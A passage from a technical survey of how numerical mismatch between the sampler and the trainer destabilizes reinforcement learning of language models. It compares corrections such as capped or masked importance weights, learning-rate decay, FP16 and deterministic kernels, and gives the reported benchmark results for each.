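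In the two-token example, as in this account of numerical discrepancy, the gap between sampler and trainer stays constant and the trainer moves by a similar amount at each step. The real runs with the quantized sampler deteriorated faster. Without correction, their distance grew eightfold between steps 20 and 40. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the weights, so moving by a similar amount at each step should have increased the distance at most fourfold. Some other effect probably amplified the error, perhaps a damaged policy learning from worse responses.

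### The discrepancy-lag correction

Li and colleagues base a method, the discrepancy-lag correction, on their account. The trainer runs the responses through the sampler's old weights to separate numerical discrepancy from policy lag. It then applies the PPO clip to the update ratio, which contains only policy lag. It also subtracts the sampler's average of the clipped score to remove the drift that numerical discrepancy causes.

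The sampler receives new weights when the effective sample size of the update ratios falls below half the batch size. As a fraction of the batch size, the effective sample size is one divided by the average squared ratio. For example, if half the tokens had a ratio of 2 and the rest had a ratio of 0, the fraction would be one half, because only half the tokens would contribute.

On Qwen3-1.7B with a stale sampler, importance sampling rose above the noise floor at step 11, as the effective sample size fell below one half, and ended at 0.5% accuracy. The discrepancy-lag correction reached 51.9%, compared with 57.6% for on-policy training, and refreshed the sampler only once in 40 steps. Without that refresh, two of three runs ended below the initial accuracy of 33.4%.

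The usual measurement, made on text from the stale sampler, did not detect those two failures because the trained models had shifted toward tokens that the sampler almost never drew. The models still looked close to models trained on-policy on that text, and the damage was visible only in their own responses. In those responses, tokens to which the initial model assigned less than 0.1% probability accounted for about 90% of the KL divergence from that model, compared with at most 14% before the collapse. A KL estimate computed only on the sampler's responses can therefore stay low while the policy breaks down.

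The method is slow. A step took 113 seconds, including about 19 for a redundant calculation, compared with 53 for importance sampling. Its advantage also shrinks when the sampler is more up to date. In an asynchronous system where the sampler was at most four versions behind, the method reached 55.9% in a single run, compared with 52.9% for importance sampling. Copying the weights took at most 1.5 seconds, so refreshing the sampler more often, rather than letting it lag by 40 steps, would have added little time in these experiments.

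### Learning-rate decay

*Beyond Precision* reaches a different conclusion about numerical discrepancy, based on training Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. Each batch was used for one update, so the sampler always had the current weights and none of the mismatch came from policy lag. The mismatch still grew during training, and so did the gradient norm. The true gradient should shrink as a model fits its data, so the paper interprets the larger norm as noise.

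A lower learning rate reduces the effect of noise more than it slows learning. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the expected improvement from the true gradient is proportional to $\eta$, while the loss due to noise is proportional to $\eta^2$. Cutting the rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small but slowed early training, when the higher rate did no harm.

The proposed schedule therefore starts at the full rate and halves it at regular intervals until it reaches 10% of its initial value. The number of passes through the data was a poor basis for choosing the interval, because training on a quarter of the problems collapsed somewhat later than training on all of them, even though the model had seen each problem more often.

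Response length was a better warning sign, jumping from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. The paper proves that numerical discrepancy changes the gradient by at most a constant times $T^2$ for responses of $T$ tokens. Each token adds its own error, and errors at earlier tokens also change the text that later tokens follow. Tripling the length raises this bound ninefold, though the actual error may grow more slowly.

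The halving interval is about 1.8 times the step at which the length jumps.

| Model | Length jumps at step | Best interval | Other intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 110 | 204 steps | 125 was also stable; 250 only delayed the collapse |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 90 | 160 steps | 204 led to a decline in AIME 2024 accuracy |

The factor of 1.8 was fitted to these same two models and still needs testing elsewhere. Starting too early did little harm in either case. The schedule also stabilized a run in which discarding tokens with large importance ratios had failed, and one in which both programs used FP16.

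The runs by Li and colleagues do not rule out the growth that *Beyond Precision* found. They lasted 40 steps and allowed at most 377 tokens per response, whereas the mismatch in *Beyond Precision* began to grow around step 300. That paper's indicator also sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so longer responses raise it even if the per-token discrepancy is unchanged. But response length jumped about 200 steps before the mismatch grew, so length alone cannot explain the increase.

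It is less clear whether learning-rate decay prevents the damage or postpones it. Drift and learning are both proportional to the learning rate, so if drift were the whole problem, a rate of $10^{-7}$ would only delay the collapse from step 300 to about step 3,000. Li and colleagues observed this scaling with a stale sampler, where halving the rate produced nearly the same changes in the weights after twice as many steps. In *Beyond Precision*, however, the two runs differed in more than speed. The slow run's accuracy rose suddenly around step 1,500, while the fast run improved steadily and then collapsed. This suggests that noise matters as well as drift, but it is a single comparison.

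Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking*, describe another way in which an error can grow during training. If tokens have the wrong weights, the training objective differs from the intended one, and the optimizer can increase that difference instead of the reward. To test this, they deliberately distorted the token weights and tracked

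$$J=\sum_t A_t\,(\varphi_t-1),$$

where $\varphi_t$ is the distorted weight. This sum grew abnormally during training with the distortion, compared with the original setup. Leaving out the mismatch ratio also gives tokens the wrong weights, so the same mechanism could operate there. Because the distortion was artificial, the experiment does not show how strongly ordinary rounding would trigger it.

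### Limits and reformulations of score centering

Aghajohari and colleagues prove that score centering over the full vocabulary gives the same gradient as replacing the trainer's logits with the sampler's before computing the loss. The two-token example shows this, since centering turns $1-p$ and $-p$ into $1-q$ and $-q$. They argue that training should improve the sampler, because people will use the model through an inference program, and that the trainer only serves to estimate the sampler's gradient. This argument is strongest when the deployed model uses the same number formats as the sampler.

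Their method, Sampler Replay, extends the replacement to the vectors inside the network. At every layer, the trainer continues from the vector the sampler recorded but still computes gradients through its own operations. When the sampler's weights had a fixed offset, the cosine similarity between the trainer's first-layer gradient and the sampler's true gradient was 0.76 with Sampler Replay and 0.43 with score centering.

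With an 8-bit sampler and a 4-bit cache, Sampler Replay solved 55.9% of the Sokoban test puzzles and score centering solved 45.6%. Sampler Replay's result also used a second technique, which reduces the weight of tokens for which the two programs' internal vectors disagree. Without it, Sampler Replay did worse than score centering on mathematics with the same kind of sampler. Sampler Replay can require 370 GiB of storage for a batch of 256 long responses, but overlapping the transfers with computation kept the running time about the same.

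Approximating the sampler's distribution from its top 128 tokens may also cause errors. Marek and Ryabinin found no loss from this, even with 32 tokens. In a test on GSM8K with a 4-bit cache, however, Aghajohari and colleagues measured a training reward of 0.24 with the top 128 tokens and about 0.40 with the full vocabulary. In *Regularized Score Centering*, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoid the approximation by drawing extra tokens from the sampler at each position and averaging their scores, which gives an unbiased estimate of $\bar s$. Every version they tested finished with a higher evaluation score than the top-128 method, though the mathematics comparisons used one seed each.

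Even exact centering leaves an error that grows with policy lag. The value of a token depends on what the model writes next, but the rewards reflect the sampler's continuations rather than those the current trainer would write. The difference can be large for agents, whose early actions determine which choices they have later. Bai and colleagues therefore penalize $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ to keep the trainer close to the policy that generated the data. They also cap importance weights.

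| Task | Score centering with capped weights | PPO clip with importance weights | With the KL penalty added to centering and capped weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 52.2% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| AppWorld (using apps) | 12.3% | 9.4% | 14.0% |
| TextWorld (cooking games) | 92.1% | 99.7% | 99.95% |

The penalty clearly helped score centering on WebShop, but an older clipping method did equally well there. On mathematics with a dense model, the penalty changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

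A penalty toward the sampler could also reintroduce drift. In the two-token example, a penalty of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ changes the log-odds by $\beta(q-p)$ per step, exactly as a constant reward of $\beta$ would, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ has nearly the same effect for small gaps. If the sampler is only stale, the penalty limits policy lag by pulling the trainer back toward its earlier policy. But if the sampler always has the same numerical offset from the trainer, the pull continues for as long as training does.

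Aghajohari and colleagues tested a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ together with score centering. Training collapsed when the sampler's weights had a fixed offset, as expected from this reasoning. The penalty helped slightly with an 8-bit sampler, perhaps because quantization errors change as the weights change and so do not always push training in the same direction.

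## Corrections that reweight or discard tokens

With recomputation, PPO clips the right quantity but leaves the mismatch ratio $m=p_{\text{old}}/q_{\text{old}}$ out of the gradient. The direct fix is to multiply each token's loss by $m$, which makes the average gradient correct at every position, given the text before it. A few tokens with huge ratios can then dominate a batch, so most programs limit the ratio or discard tokens where it is extreme.

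### Why exact weights are noisy

Suppose a batch has $n$ independent tokens, and no token's gradient is longer than $b$. Yu and colleagues show that the weighted gradient $\hat g$ then differs from its target $g$ by

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-g\|^2\;\le\;\frac{b^2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[m^2].$$

If every weight were 1, the last factor would be 1. With exact weights, it depends on how often the two programs disagree badly, because $m=p+(1-p)e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the difference in log-odds.

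Yu and colleagues measured this factor by scoring about 511,000 tokens in both programs with Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, a trained mixture-of-experts model. The average of $e^\varepsilon$ was 7.07, and the average of its square was 9.2 million. For both averages to hold, at least one token's odds must have differed between the programs by a factor of more than 1.3 million.

The factor $1-p$ keeps most of this from reaching the model's parameters. Even so, the average square of $(1-p)e^\varepsilon$ was 22.9, which makes the error bound more than 20 times as large as it would be with token weights of 1. At least one token must have had a weight above 140. When the same team trained this model with exact token weights, the gradient norm peaked at about 70, compared with about 3 when it limited the weights.

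The exact weight for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, which is far noisier than a single ratio. Li and Liu (2025) show that its variance can grow exponentially with the number of tokens. Yang and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 0.0011 per token between two ways of running a dense BF16 model, which implies a variance of about 0.0022 in each token's ratio. If the errors are independent, the average squared product is about 9 for a response of 1,000 tokens and about 3.5 billion for one of 10,000.

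### Capping or masking single tokens

Truncated importance sampling (TIS) replaces the weight $m$ with

$$\min(m,\,C),$$

where the cap $C$ is often 2. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed it after finding tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and the FSDP trainer gave 0. Every token stays in the batch, but those above the cap count for less than they should, which biases the gradient. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, a later paper on the method, reports better training in BF16 and stable training even with an aggressively quantized sampler.

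For all these weights, the denominator must be the probability that the sampler used. Yao and colleagues had to patch vLLM because its newer engine did not return probabilities that included the sampling adjustments. The program must also treat the weight $w$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, according to verl's documentation, differentiating $w \log p$ would add a term $\log p\,\nabla w$ that does not belong in the policy gradient.

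IcePop, which *Every Step Evolves* (2025) uses to train the trillion-parameter reasoning model Ring-1T, discards tokens instead of capping them:

$$w=\begin{cases}m & \text{if }\alpha\le m\le\beta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Tokens are discarded on the assumption that an extremely high or low ratio indicates a faulty calculation, so the token's gradient is not worth keeping at any weight. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the report on another reasoning model, describes masking tokens with ratios outside the range 0.5 to 5 to avoid the noisy updates that very large ratios cause. *InftyThink+* (2026) adopts IcePop for reasoning over many rounds, where small discrepancies can accumulate. In the Ring-1T experiments, both IcePop and TIS kept training stable, and the gap between the two programs stayed relatively small with IcePop.

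A fixed interval mostly masks unlikely tokens, because their ratios are the most sensitive to a difference in log-odds. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026), who also worked on IcePop, conclude that a fixed interval masks too many of these tokens. In their runs, it masked fewer tokens as training went on, even though the gap between the programs was widening. *Every Step Evolves* instead reports a sharp rise in masking, so the trend seems to depend on the run.

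Their replacement, KPop, treats the next token as a choice between two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. The KL divergence between the two programs is then

$$D(p,q)=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

KPop keeps the weight $m$ if both $D(p,q)$ and $D(q,p)$ are at most a threshold, and discards the token otherwise. Yu and colleagues used a threshold of 2.

They also found a rounding error in the KPop code they tested. In FP32, the probability of a nearly certain token can round to exactly 1, and the second term of $D$ then involves zero divided by zero or an infinite logarithm. The code counted such tokens as out of bounds and reported masking 22% of all tokens. Recalculating in double precision gave 0.45%.

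### Weights for whole responses

*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from four failed GRPO runs that trained Qwen3-14B-Base to use tools over several turns. Gradients exploded in all four, including the runs with one update per batch, and the usual fixes did not help.

One way to address such failures is to base each token's weight on the product of all the mismatch ratios in a response, $M=\prod_t m_t$. Sequence-level truncation gives every token the weight $\min(M,C)$. Sequence-level masking gives every token the weight $M$ if $M$ is within set limits and otherwise discards the response. verl recommends truncation for moderate mismatches and masking when responses with large weights are likely to be garbage.

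A limit on the product of the token ratios discards long responses more often than short ones. In verl's example, an average ratio of 1.1 multiplies to 2.6 over 10 tokens and to about 13,800 over 100, so the limit removes long chains of reasoning even if each step is as good as in a short answer. Smaller discrepancies have the same effect. Assuming the BF16 discrepancy above and independent, normally distributed errors in the log-ratios, the product stays between 0.5 and 2 for about 85% of 100-token responses but only 28% of 1,000-token ones. When Yu and colleagues applied these limits to a mixture-of-experts model whose responses averaged about 300 tokens, the limits discarded 95% of the responses.

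The geometric mean $M^{1/T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, does not grow with length in this way. verl rejects responses whose geometric mean falls outside narrow limits, such as 0.999 and 1.001. It can also reject responses when the average of $k_3$, computed from the mismatch ratio, exceeds a threshold between 0.001 and 0.01. Both tests only filter responses, so verl recommends combining them with capped token weights. According to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted the geometric-mean version.

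Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, changes the PPO ratio itself. Each response gets a single ratio,

$$s=\left(\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^{1/T},$$

and PPO clips it once for the whole response. This prevents a few tokens from dominating. Hugging Face's *From GRPO to DAPO and GSPO* gives the large variance of token ratios in mixture-of-experts models as the motivation.

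GSPO does not fully correct for numerical discrepancy. With recomputation, $s$ is 1 on the first update regardless of the sampler's probabilities. Putting the sampler's probabilities in the denominator would include the discrepancy, but GSPO's clipping limits are very tight, at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it in Yu and colleagues' runs. A discrepancy of 0.0011 nats per token would put a typical response below the lower limit before the first update.

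### Calibrated importance sampling

Yu and colleagues' own method, calibrated importance sampling, relies on their finding that $\varepsilon$ has nearly the same spread at every confidence level. A difference in log-odds that is abnormal for an unlikely token is then also abnormal for a likely one, so the method caps $e^\varepsilon$ at the same value, $1+\lambda$, for all tokens. Substituting this cap into $m=p+(1-p)e^\varepsilon$ gives

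$$m\;\le\;p+(1-p)(1+\lambda)=1+\lambda(1-p).$$

The cap on the weight is therefore tighter for more probable tokens. With the default $\lambda=2.3$, the cap is 3.3 for a token with probability near 0 and 1.023 for one with probability 0.99. By contrast, a fixed cap of $C=2$ lets the odds differ by a factor of 2.4 when $p=0.3$ and by a factor of 1,001 when $p=0.999$.

There is no lower limit, because small ratios add little noise. In the trained model, tokens with ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance of $m$.

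For nearly certain tokens, the cap comes so close to 1 that stored log-probabilities cannot represent the difference. The method would then cut off upward rounding errors and leave downward ones in place. Yu and colleagues prevent this with a floor $\kappa=0.005$, set to the storage resolution of the log-probabilities:

$$w=\min\left\{m,\;1+\lambda\max(1-p,\,\kappa)\right\}.$$

Without the floor, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 34.78% to 29.02%, almost back to the untrained model's 28.93%. A floor of 0.1 was too high and gave 32.17%.

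The table below applies the rules to three tokens. Token A has the probabilities that the LongCat team saw in its worst cases. For the sequence-level rules, the three tokens form one complete response, with $M=0.125$.

| Rule | A: $p=0.01$, $q=0.4$ | B: $p=0.3$, $q=0.1$ | C: $p=0.999$, $q=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weight | 0.025 | 3.00 | 1.67 |
| TIS, $C=2$ | 0.025 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| IcePop, 0.5 to 5 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.67 |
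| KPop, threshold 2 | 0.025 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Calibrated, $\lambda=2.3$ | 0.025 | 2.61 | 1.01 |
| Sequence truncation, $C=2$ | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Sequence masking, 0.5 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GSPO with recomputation, first update | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A fixed limit on the ratio can miss a large mismatch. For token C, the two programs' odds differ by a factor of 666, but the ratio of their probabilities is only 1.67, so neither TIS nor IcePop changes the token's weight.

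Yu and colleagues tested whether it matters which tokens a cap affects. Lowering the TIS cap to 1.13 affected 4.3% of tokens, close to the 3.8% for calibrated importance sampling, but average accuracy was only 8.88%. The low fixed cap mostly reduced the weights of uncertain tokens. In another test, they kept the calibrated upper cap but raised every weight below $(1+p)/2$ to that value, and accuracy fell to 6.01%. For a token like A, this rule raises the weight from 0.025 to 0.505, which restores much of the influence of a token that the sampler should rarely have chosen.

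### Results on three mixture-of-experts models

For the main comparison, Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K for 87 steps, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens. The table gives the average accuracy on the five benchmarks over three seeds.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.93% | 35.21% | 67.84% |
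| No correction | 30.99% | 35.83% | 68.26% |
| Exact weights | 32.48% | 35.47% | 68.72% |
| TIS | 31.40% | 36.02% | 69.14% |
| IcePop | 34.18% | 36.73% | 68.99% |
| KPop, corrected code | 33.50% | 36.22% | 69.06% |
| Sequence truncation | 32.28% | 35.95% | 68.99% |
| Sequence masking | 31.15% | 36.10% | 68.68% |
| GSPO | 28.90% | 36.47% | 69.23% |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.78% | 37.16% | 69.88% |

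Calibrated importance sampling has the highest average on all three models, but its lead over the next-best method is 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, and its standard deviation across seeds is 0.25 to 0.73. Yu and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ on the first model and left the other methods at their default settings. On that model, the method scored below IcePop at each of the six other positive values of $\lambda$ they tried. The results on the other two models are better evidence for the method, because $\lambda$ was already fixed.

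The ranking of the older methods changes from model to model. GSPO was the worst on the first model and the second best on the third. Exact weights did better than using no correction on two of the three models despite their noise, though 87 steps may be too few for that noise to cause a collapse.

Unlike the others, the baseline without correction skipped the trainer's extra pass over the responses, so it presumably used the sampler's probabilities in the PPO ratio, as in bypass. False clipping may therefore explain part of its lower accuracy.

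### Which corrections come closest to exact matching

Accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the damage a correction has undone. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* compares corrected vLLM runs with a run whose sampler, VeXact, reproduces the trainer's log-probabilities exactly. All runs trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO.

Two of the corrections only rejected whole responses. One measured the discrepancy with the mismatch ratio $p_{\text{old}}/q_{\text{old}}$, and the other used the full ratio $p_\theta/q_{\text{old}}$. Filtering by the mismatch ratio led to higher rewards. The full ratio also reflects policy updates made since sampling, which PPO's clip already limits, so a filter based on it can reject a response just because training has changed its probability.

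Combining this filter with token weights capped at 2 gave the closest match to the VeXact run. According to the paper, each part of the correction catches cases that the other misses, because some responses contain a few extreme tokens but look normal overall, while others accumulate many small discrepancies. Whether the filter used $k_1$ or $k_3$ made little difference.

The experiment does not show that rejection and token weights are both necessary. The runs with rejection alone used the sampler's probabilities in the PPO ratio, while the combined runs used the trainer's, so adding token weights also removed false clipping. The paper did not test capped weights without rejection, so the improvement could come mostly from the weights. The result also covers only one small dense model.

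The rejection threshold is also hard to interpret. The paper's formula rejects a response if the estimates for its tokens sum to more than 0.001. At 0.0011 per token, hardly any long response would pass, so the threshold probably applies to the average, as in verl. Even then, an ordinary BF16 discrepancy could cause many rejections.

### Earlier text, lost data and thresholds

Token weights correct the choice of each token given the text before it, but they don't correct the probability of that earlier text, which the sampler also generated. At 0.0011 nats per token, the sampler's and trainer's distributions over 1,000-token responses differ by 1.1 nats. Li and Liu show that the bias from leaving the earlier text uncorrected can grow with the square of the response length, as does the bound in *Beyond Precision*. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu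 and colleagues point out that the classical bounds on this error become too loose to guarantee anything for long responses.

Whole-response weights would remove this bias, but they are so noisy that programs have to truncate or reject most of them. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, neither sequence truncation nor sequence masking beat IcePop on any model. But those responses were short, and the bias should matter most for answers of tens of thousands of tokens. One compromise is to combine token weights with a length-independent filter, which leaves the earlier text uncorrected but removes the responses where the two programs' probabilities differ most.

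Masking also discards data, and how much depends on whether it removes tokens or responses. IcePop masked 0.1–0.2% of tokens for most of the Ring-1T run and 3.6% in Yu and colleagues' runs, where it still beat TIS on two of the three models. A token below IcePop's lower limit would have had a weight under 0.5 without masking, so discarding it loses little information. Discarding 95% of responses loses much more, especially if the longest ones are the most likely to be removed. The VeXact paper acknowledges that its filter may discard useful data.

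Researchers set the thresholds mostly by trial and error, and bad ones can be worse than no correction. In the Ring-1T experiments, narrowing IcePop's interval to between 0.5 and 2 destabilized training immediately. Guo and colleagues saw the discrepancy grow sharply with limits of 0.4 and 5, although *INTELLECT-3* used nearly the same limits and its benchmark scores were still rising when training ended. Calibrated importance sampling derives the shape of its cap from measurements but still needs a value for $\lambda$. A fairly wide range works, since values from 0.45 to 9.2 all gave higher accuracy than no correction.

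The VeXact paper suggests calibrating thresholds against an exactly matched run, which is practical only with enough compute for such a run. Measuring the mismatch without correcting it is a first step that takes less compute. The training framework swift can do this by logging the effective sample size and KL estimates, according to its *training inference mismatch* page.

Most of these corrections also need the trainer's old log-probabilities, which usually means an extra forward pass. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, and many trainers save memory by repeating the forward pass during the backward one. Training then takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, so an extra one adds about 25%. In Yu and colleagues' runs, the extra pass took about 28% as long as the training pass. The total time per step for the token-level methods was within 4%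 of the uncorrected run, partly because the corrected models wrote shorter responses.

Some systems can avoid this extra computation. With one update per batch, the ordinary training pass already computes $p_{\text{old}}$, so the program can calculate the weight there. For several updates per batch, verl offers a policy-gradient loss that weights responses by $p_\theta/q_{\text{old}}$, which also comes from the ordinary pass, but this loss lacks PPO clipping's limit on how far the policy can move.

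## Removing the discrepancy at its source

Token weights and masks correct the gradient, but training still optimizes the trainer's probabilities. Users get responses from an inference program like the sampler, and Qi and colleagues call the resulting loss of performance the deployment gap. Making the trainer and the inference program agree would close this gap and also correct the gradient.

### FP16 in both programs

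The simplest change is to replace BF16 with FP16 in both programs. FP16 values are one-eighth as far apart, so rounding errors should be about eight times smaller. The KL divergence between the programs is roughly proportional to the square of those errors, so it should fall by a factor of about 64. Yang and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.0011 per token in BF16 and 0.000018 in FP16, a factor of about 61.

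The drawback of FP16 is its narrow range. The smallest positive number it can store is about $6\times10^{-8}$, so a gradient of $10^{-8}$ rounds to zero. Loss scaling by a factor of 65,536 turns this gradient into 0.00066, which FP16 can represent. But if the factor is too large, other gradients exceed FP16's maximum of 65,504 and become infinite. Training software therefore adjusts the factor automatically, lowering it as soon as an infinite gradient appears and raising it after a number of steps without one. Qi and colleagues argue that the wider range of BF16 matters less in fine-tuning because pretraining has already settled the size of the weights and intermediate values.

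The first comparison of the formats involved no training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B generated 32 responses to each question from two mathematics competitions, and the training software recalculated their probabilities with the same weights. For whole responses, the mismatch in log-probability was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. The format had little effect on accuracy. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32. So if FP16 improves training, it is probably not because the model reasons better in that format.

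For the training runs, Qi and colleagues built a set of problems that a sound algorithm should be able to master. They sampled 40 answers to each problem in the MATH dataset and kept the 1,460 problems that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so that every problem was within its reach but not trivial. An algorithm passes the test if its training accuracy rises above a high threshold, such as 95%. They ran the test in verl and in a second framework, Oat.

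| Loss | Format | Peak training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% in verl, 84% in Oat | Collapsed |
| GRPO with truncated importance sampling | BF16 | 82% in verl, 88% in Oat | Collapsed |
| GRPO with sequence-level masking | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with whole-response weights | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

The FP16 run also scored higher on AIME 2024 (39%) than the stable BF16 run (34%). Qi and colleagues attribute this to the deployment gap, but the BF16 run also learned more slowly because its whole-response weights were noisy, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Under FP16, the choice of algorithm made almost no difference.

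The advantage of FP16 carried over to other models. In BF16, a LoRA run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed after about 600 steps, and a 3-billion-parameter model derived from Llama became unstable after about 150. Both trained smoothly in FP16. FP16 also gave higher rewards on a dense 14-billion-parameter model and, with three losses, on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

Qi and colleagues also varied the trainer's and sampler's formats separately. With a BF16 trainer, a more precise sampler prolonged training, and an FP32 sampler prevented collapse but ran almost three times as slowly. In the TRL experiment, however, raising only the trainer's precision caused a failure. The PPO clip in that experiment acted on the sampler's recorded probabilities, whereas the GRPO loss of Qi and colleagues uses the trainer's own probabilities in its ratio, so its clip could not react to the gap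 between trainer and sampler.

FP16 does not remove the discrepancy entirely. Qi and colleagues still saw occasional spikes in verl, and they acknowledge that overflow may be a problem for very large models. *Beyond Precision* used its learning-rate schedule to stabilize a run in which both programs used FP16. In *QaRL*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that FP16 master weights with automatic loss scaling produced invalid gradients in their low-precision system, while BF16 master weights did not. In mixture-of-experts models, even a small error can still change which expert the router selects when scores are nearly tied.

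### An FP32 output layer

A narrower change is to compute only the output layer in FP32, as MiniMax did for its reasoning model M1 in 2025. This keeps digits in the logits that BF16 would lose, though one matrix product per token then takes more compute. Qi and colleagues cite two other teams that found this change insufficient to prevent collapse.

The likely reason is that the vectors entering the output layer already differ between the programs. In Yu and colleagues' dense model, the difference between the two programs' logits had a standard deviation of 0.079. If both programs rounded logits between 16 and 32 to BF16, removing that rounding would have reduced this only to about 0.06. The benefit would be even smaller in a mixture-of-experts model, where different expert choices cause much larger differences.

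### Fixing the order of addition

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab published batch-invariant kernels in September 2025. These kernels spread the requests over the GPU's cores but keep each sum on a single core, which always adds the terms in the same order (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*).

This is not enough if the two programs divide the model among different numbers of GPUs. To speed up generation, samplers often use tensor parallelism, which splits each weight matrix across several GPUs, while an FSDP trainer computes each matrix product on a single GPU. In some layers, tensor parallelism also splits the sums, so each GPU adds its share of the products and an AllReduce step combines the partial results. To sum eight products, one GPU adds them one after another, while two GPUs each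 add four and then combine the results, which produces different rounding errors.

Zhang and colleagues solve this with kernels that add in a fixed tree:

$$\big((a_1+a_2)+(a_3+a_4)\big)+\big((a_5+a_6)+(a_7+a_8)\big).$$

One GPU can compute the whole expression, two can compute one large bracket each, and four can compute one pair each. The result is the same in every case because the grouping is the same.

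The tests used 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. With ordinary kernels, Qwen3-8B wrote 12 different responses to each AIME 2024 question. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average number of different responses per question to 7.9, and adding the tree-based kernels reduced it to one.

A program that produces consistent results can still produce different results from another program, so Zhang and colleagues installed the same kernels in vLLM and in the FSDP trainer. All token probabilities then matched exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K with the sampler spread over four GPUs. Accuracy reached 73%, compared with 68% with only the batch-invariant kernels and 60% with ordinary kernels. This agrees with the VeXact results, although Jiang found no benefit from nearly exact matching over 50 steps.

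The main drawback is lower speed. For Qwen3-8B on four GPUs, batch-invariant kernels made generation 10–33% slower, and using both sets of kernels made it 22–63% slower. Gu and colleagues estimate that generation takes about 70% of training time, so with both sets, slower generation alone would lengthen training by roughly 15–44%. Zhang and colleagues describe their kernels as a demonstration that still has room for optimization.

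### Finding the operations that differ

Training may not require exact numerical agreement between the trainer and the inference engine. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* starts from an experiment with compilation, which merges several operations into one GPU routine and so changes where the program rounds to BF16. Training was stable when vLLM and the Hugging Face trainer were both compiled or both uncompiled. It collapsed in both mixed cases, one of which is the default setup.

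The paper traces the difference to three places: the RoPE path, which encodes each token's position by rotating the vectors used in attention; SwiGLU, which multiplies one set of values by a gate computed from another; and the step that adds a layer's output to the running vector and normalizes the sum. The fix keeps the trainer's intermediate results in FP32 at each place and rounds only the final output. It doesn't change the sampler or the loss.

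The default setup collapsed for all four Qwen-family models tested. Aligning all three places, or only the RoPE path, prevented this. For three of the models, the paper also measured how much each change reduced the KL divergence between the two programs and how much time it added to the trainer's forward and backward passes.

| Model | RoPE path: KL reduction | RoPE path: added time | All three: KL reduction | All three: added time |
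|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 22.1% | 1.6% | 25.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 2.0% | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8.9% | 0.9% | 12.5% | 5.3% |

It is surprising that a 3.4% reduction in the KL divergence could prevent a collapse. The average divergence is evidently a poor guide to how much harm a discrepancy does. The paper suggests that errors at some locations may affect the updates more than errors elsewhere. This would fit Marek and Ryabinin's account of drift, in which a small error that always favors the same tokens does more damage than a larger one that averages out.

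The paper looks for such systematic errors by measuring where values fall between neighboring BF16 numbers. If the values are spread evenly, upward and downward rounding errors cancel on average. The outputs of ordinary matrix products were spread almost evenly, but the values at the three affected places were not. This unevenness can't be the whole explanation, because the sums in the normalization step were the most uneven, yet the runs that aligned only the RoPE path remained stable with those sums still rounded differently.

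Greater precision on one side could also make the mismatch worse. Keeping only the SwiGLU values in FP32 increased the divergence for Qwen3-8B-Base by 11%. The results so far cover only mathematics and one model family, and other architectures may round differently in other places.

The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute describes a more general search in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026). Its team trained the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips. They ran the trainer and sampler on the same text with the same weights and looked for the layer where the difference between the two grew most. They then gave both versions of that layer identical input. If the outputs still differed, the cause lay inside the layer, and the team repeated the test on its parts until they reached a single operation. If the outputs agreed, the layer was only amplifying earlier differences.

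This search found two faults. The programs loaded a correction to the router's scores in different number formats, which is a precision mismatch. They also applied a limit on SwiGLU values differently. This is a software error, the kind of hidden difference between engines that Marek and Ryabinin warned about, and higher precision would not have fixed it.

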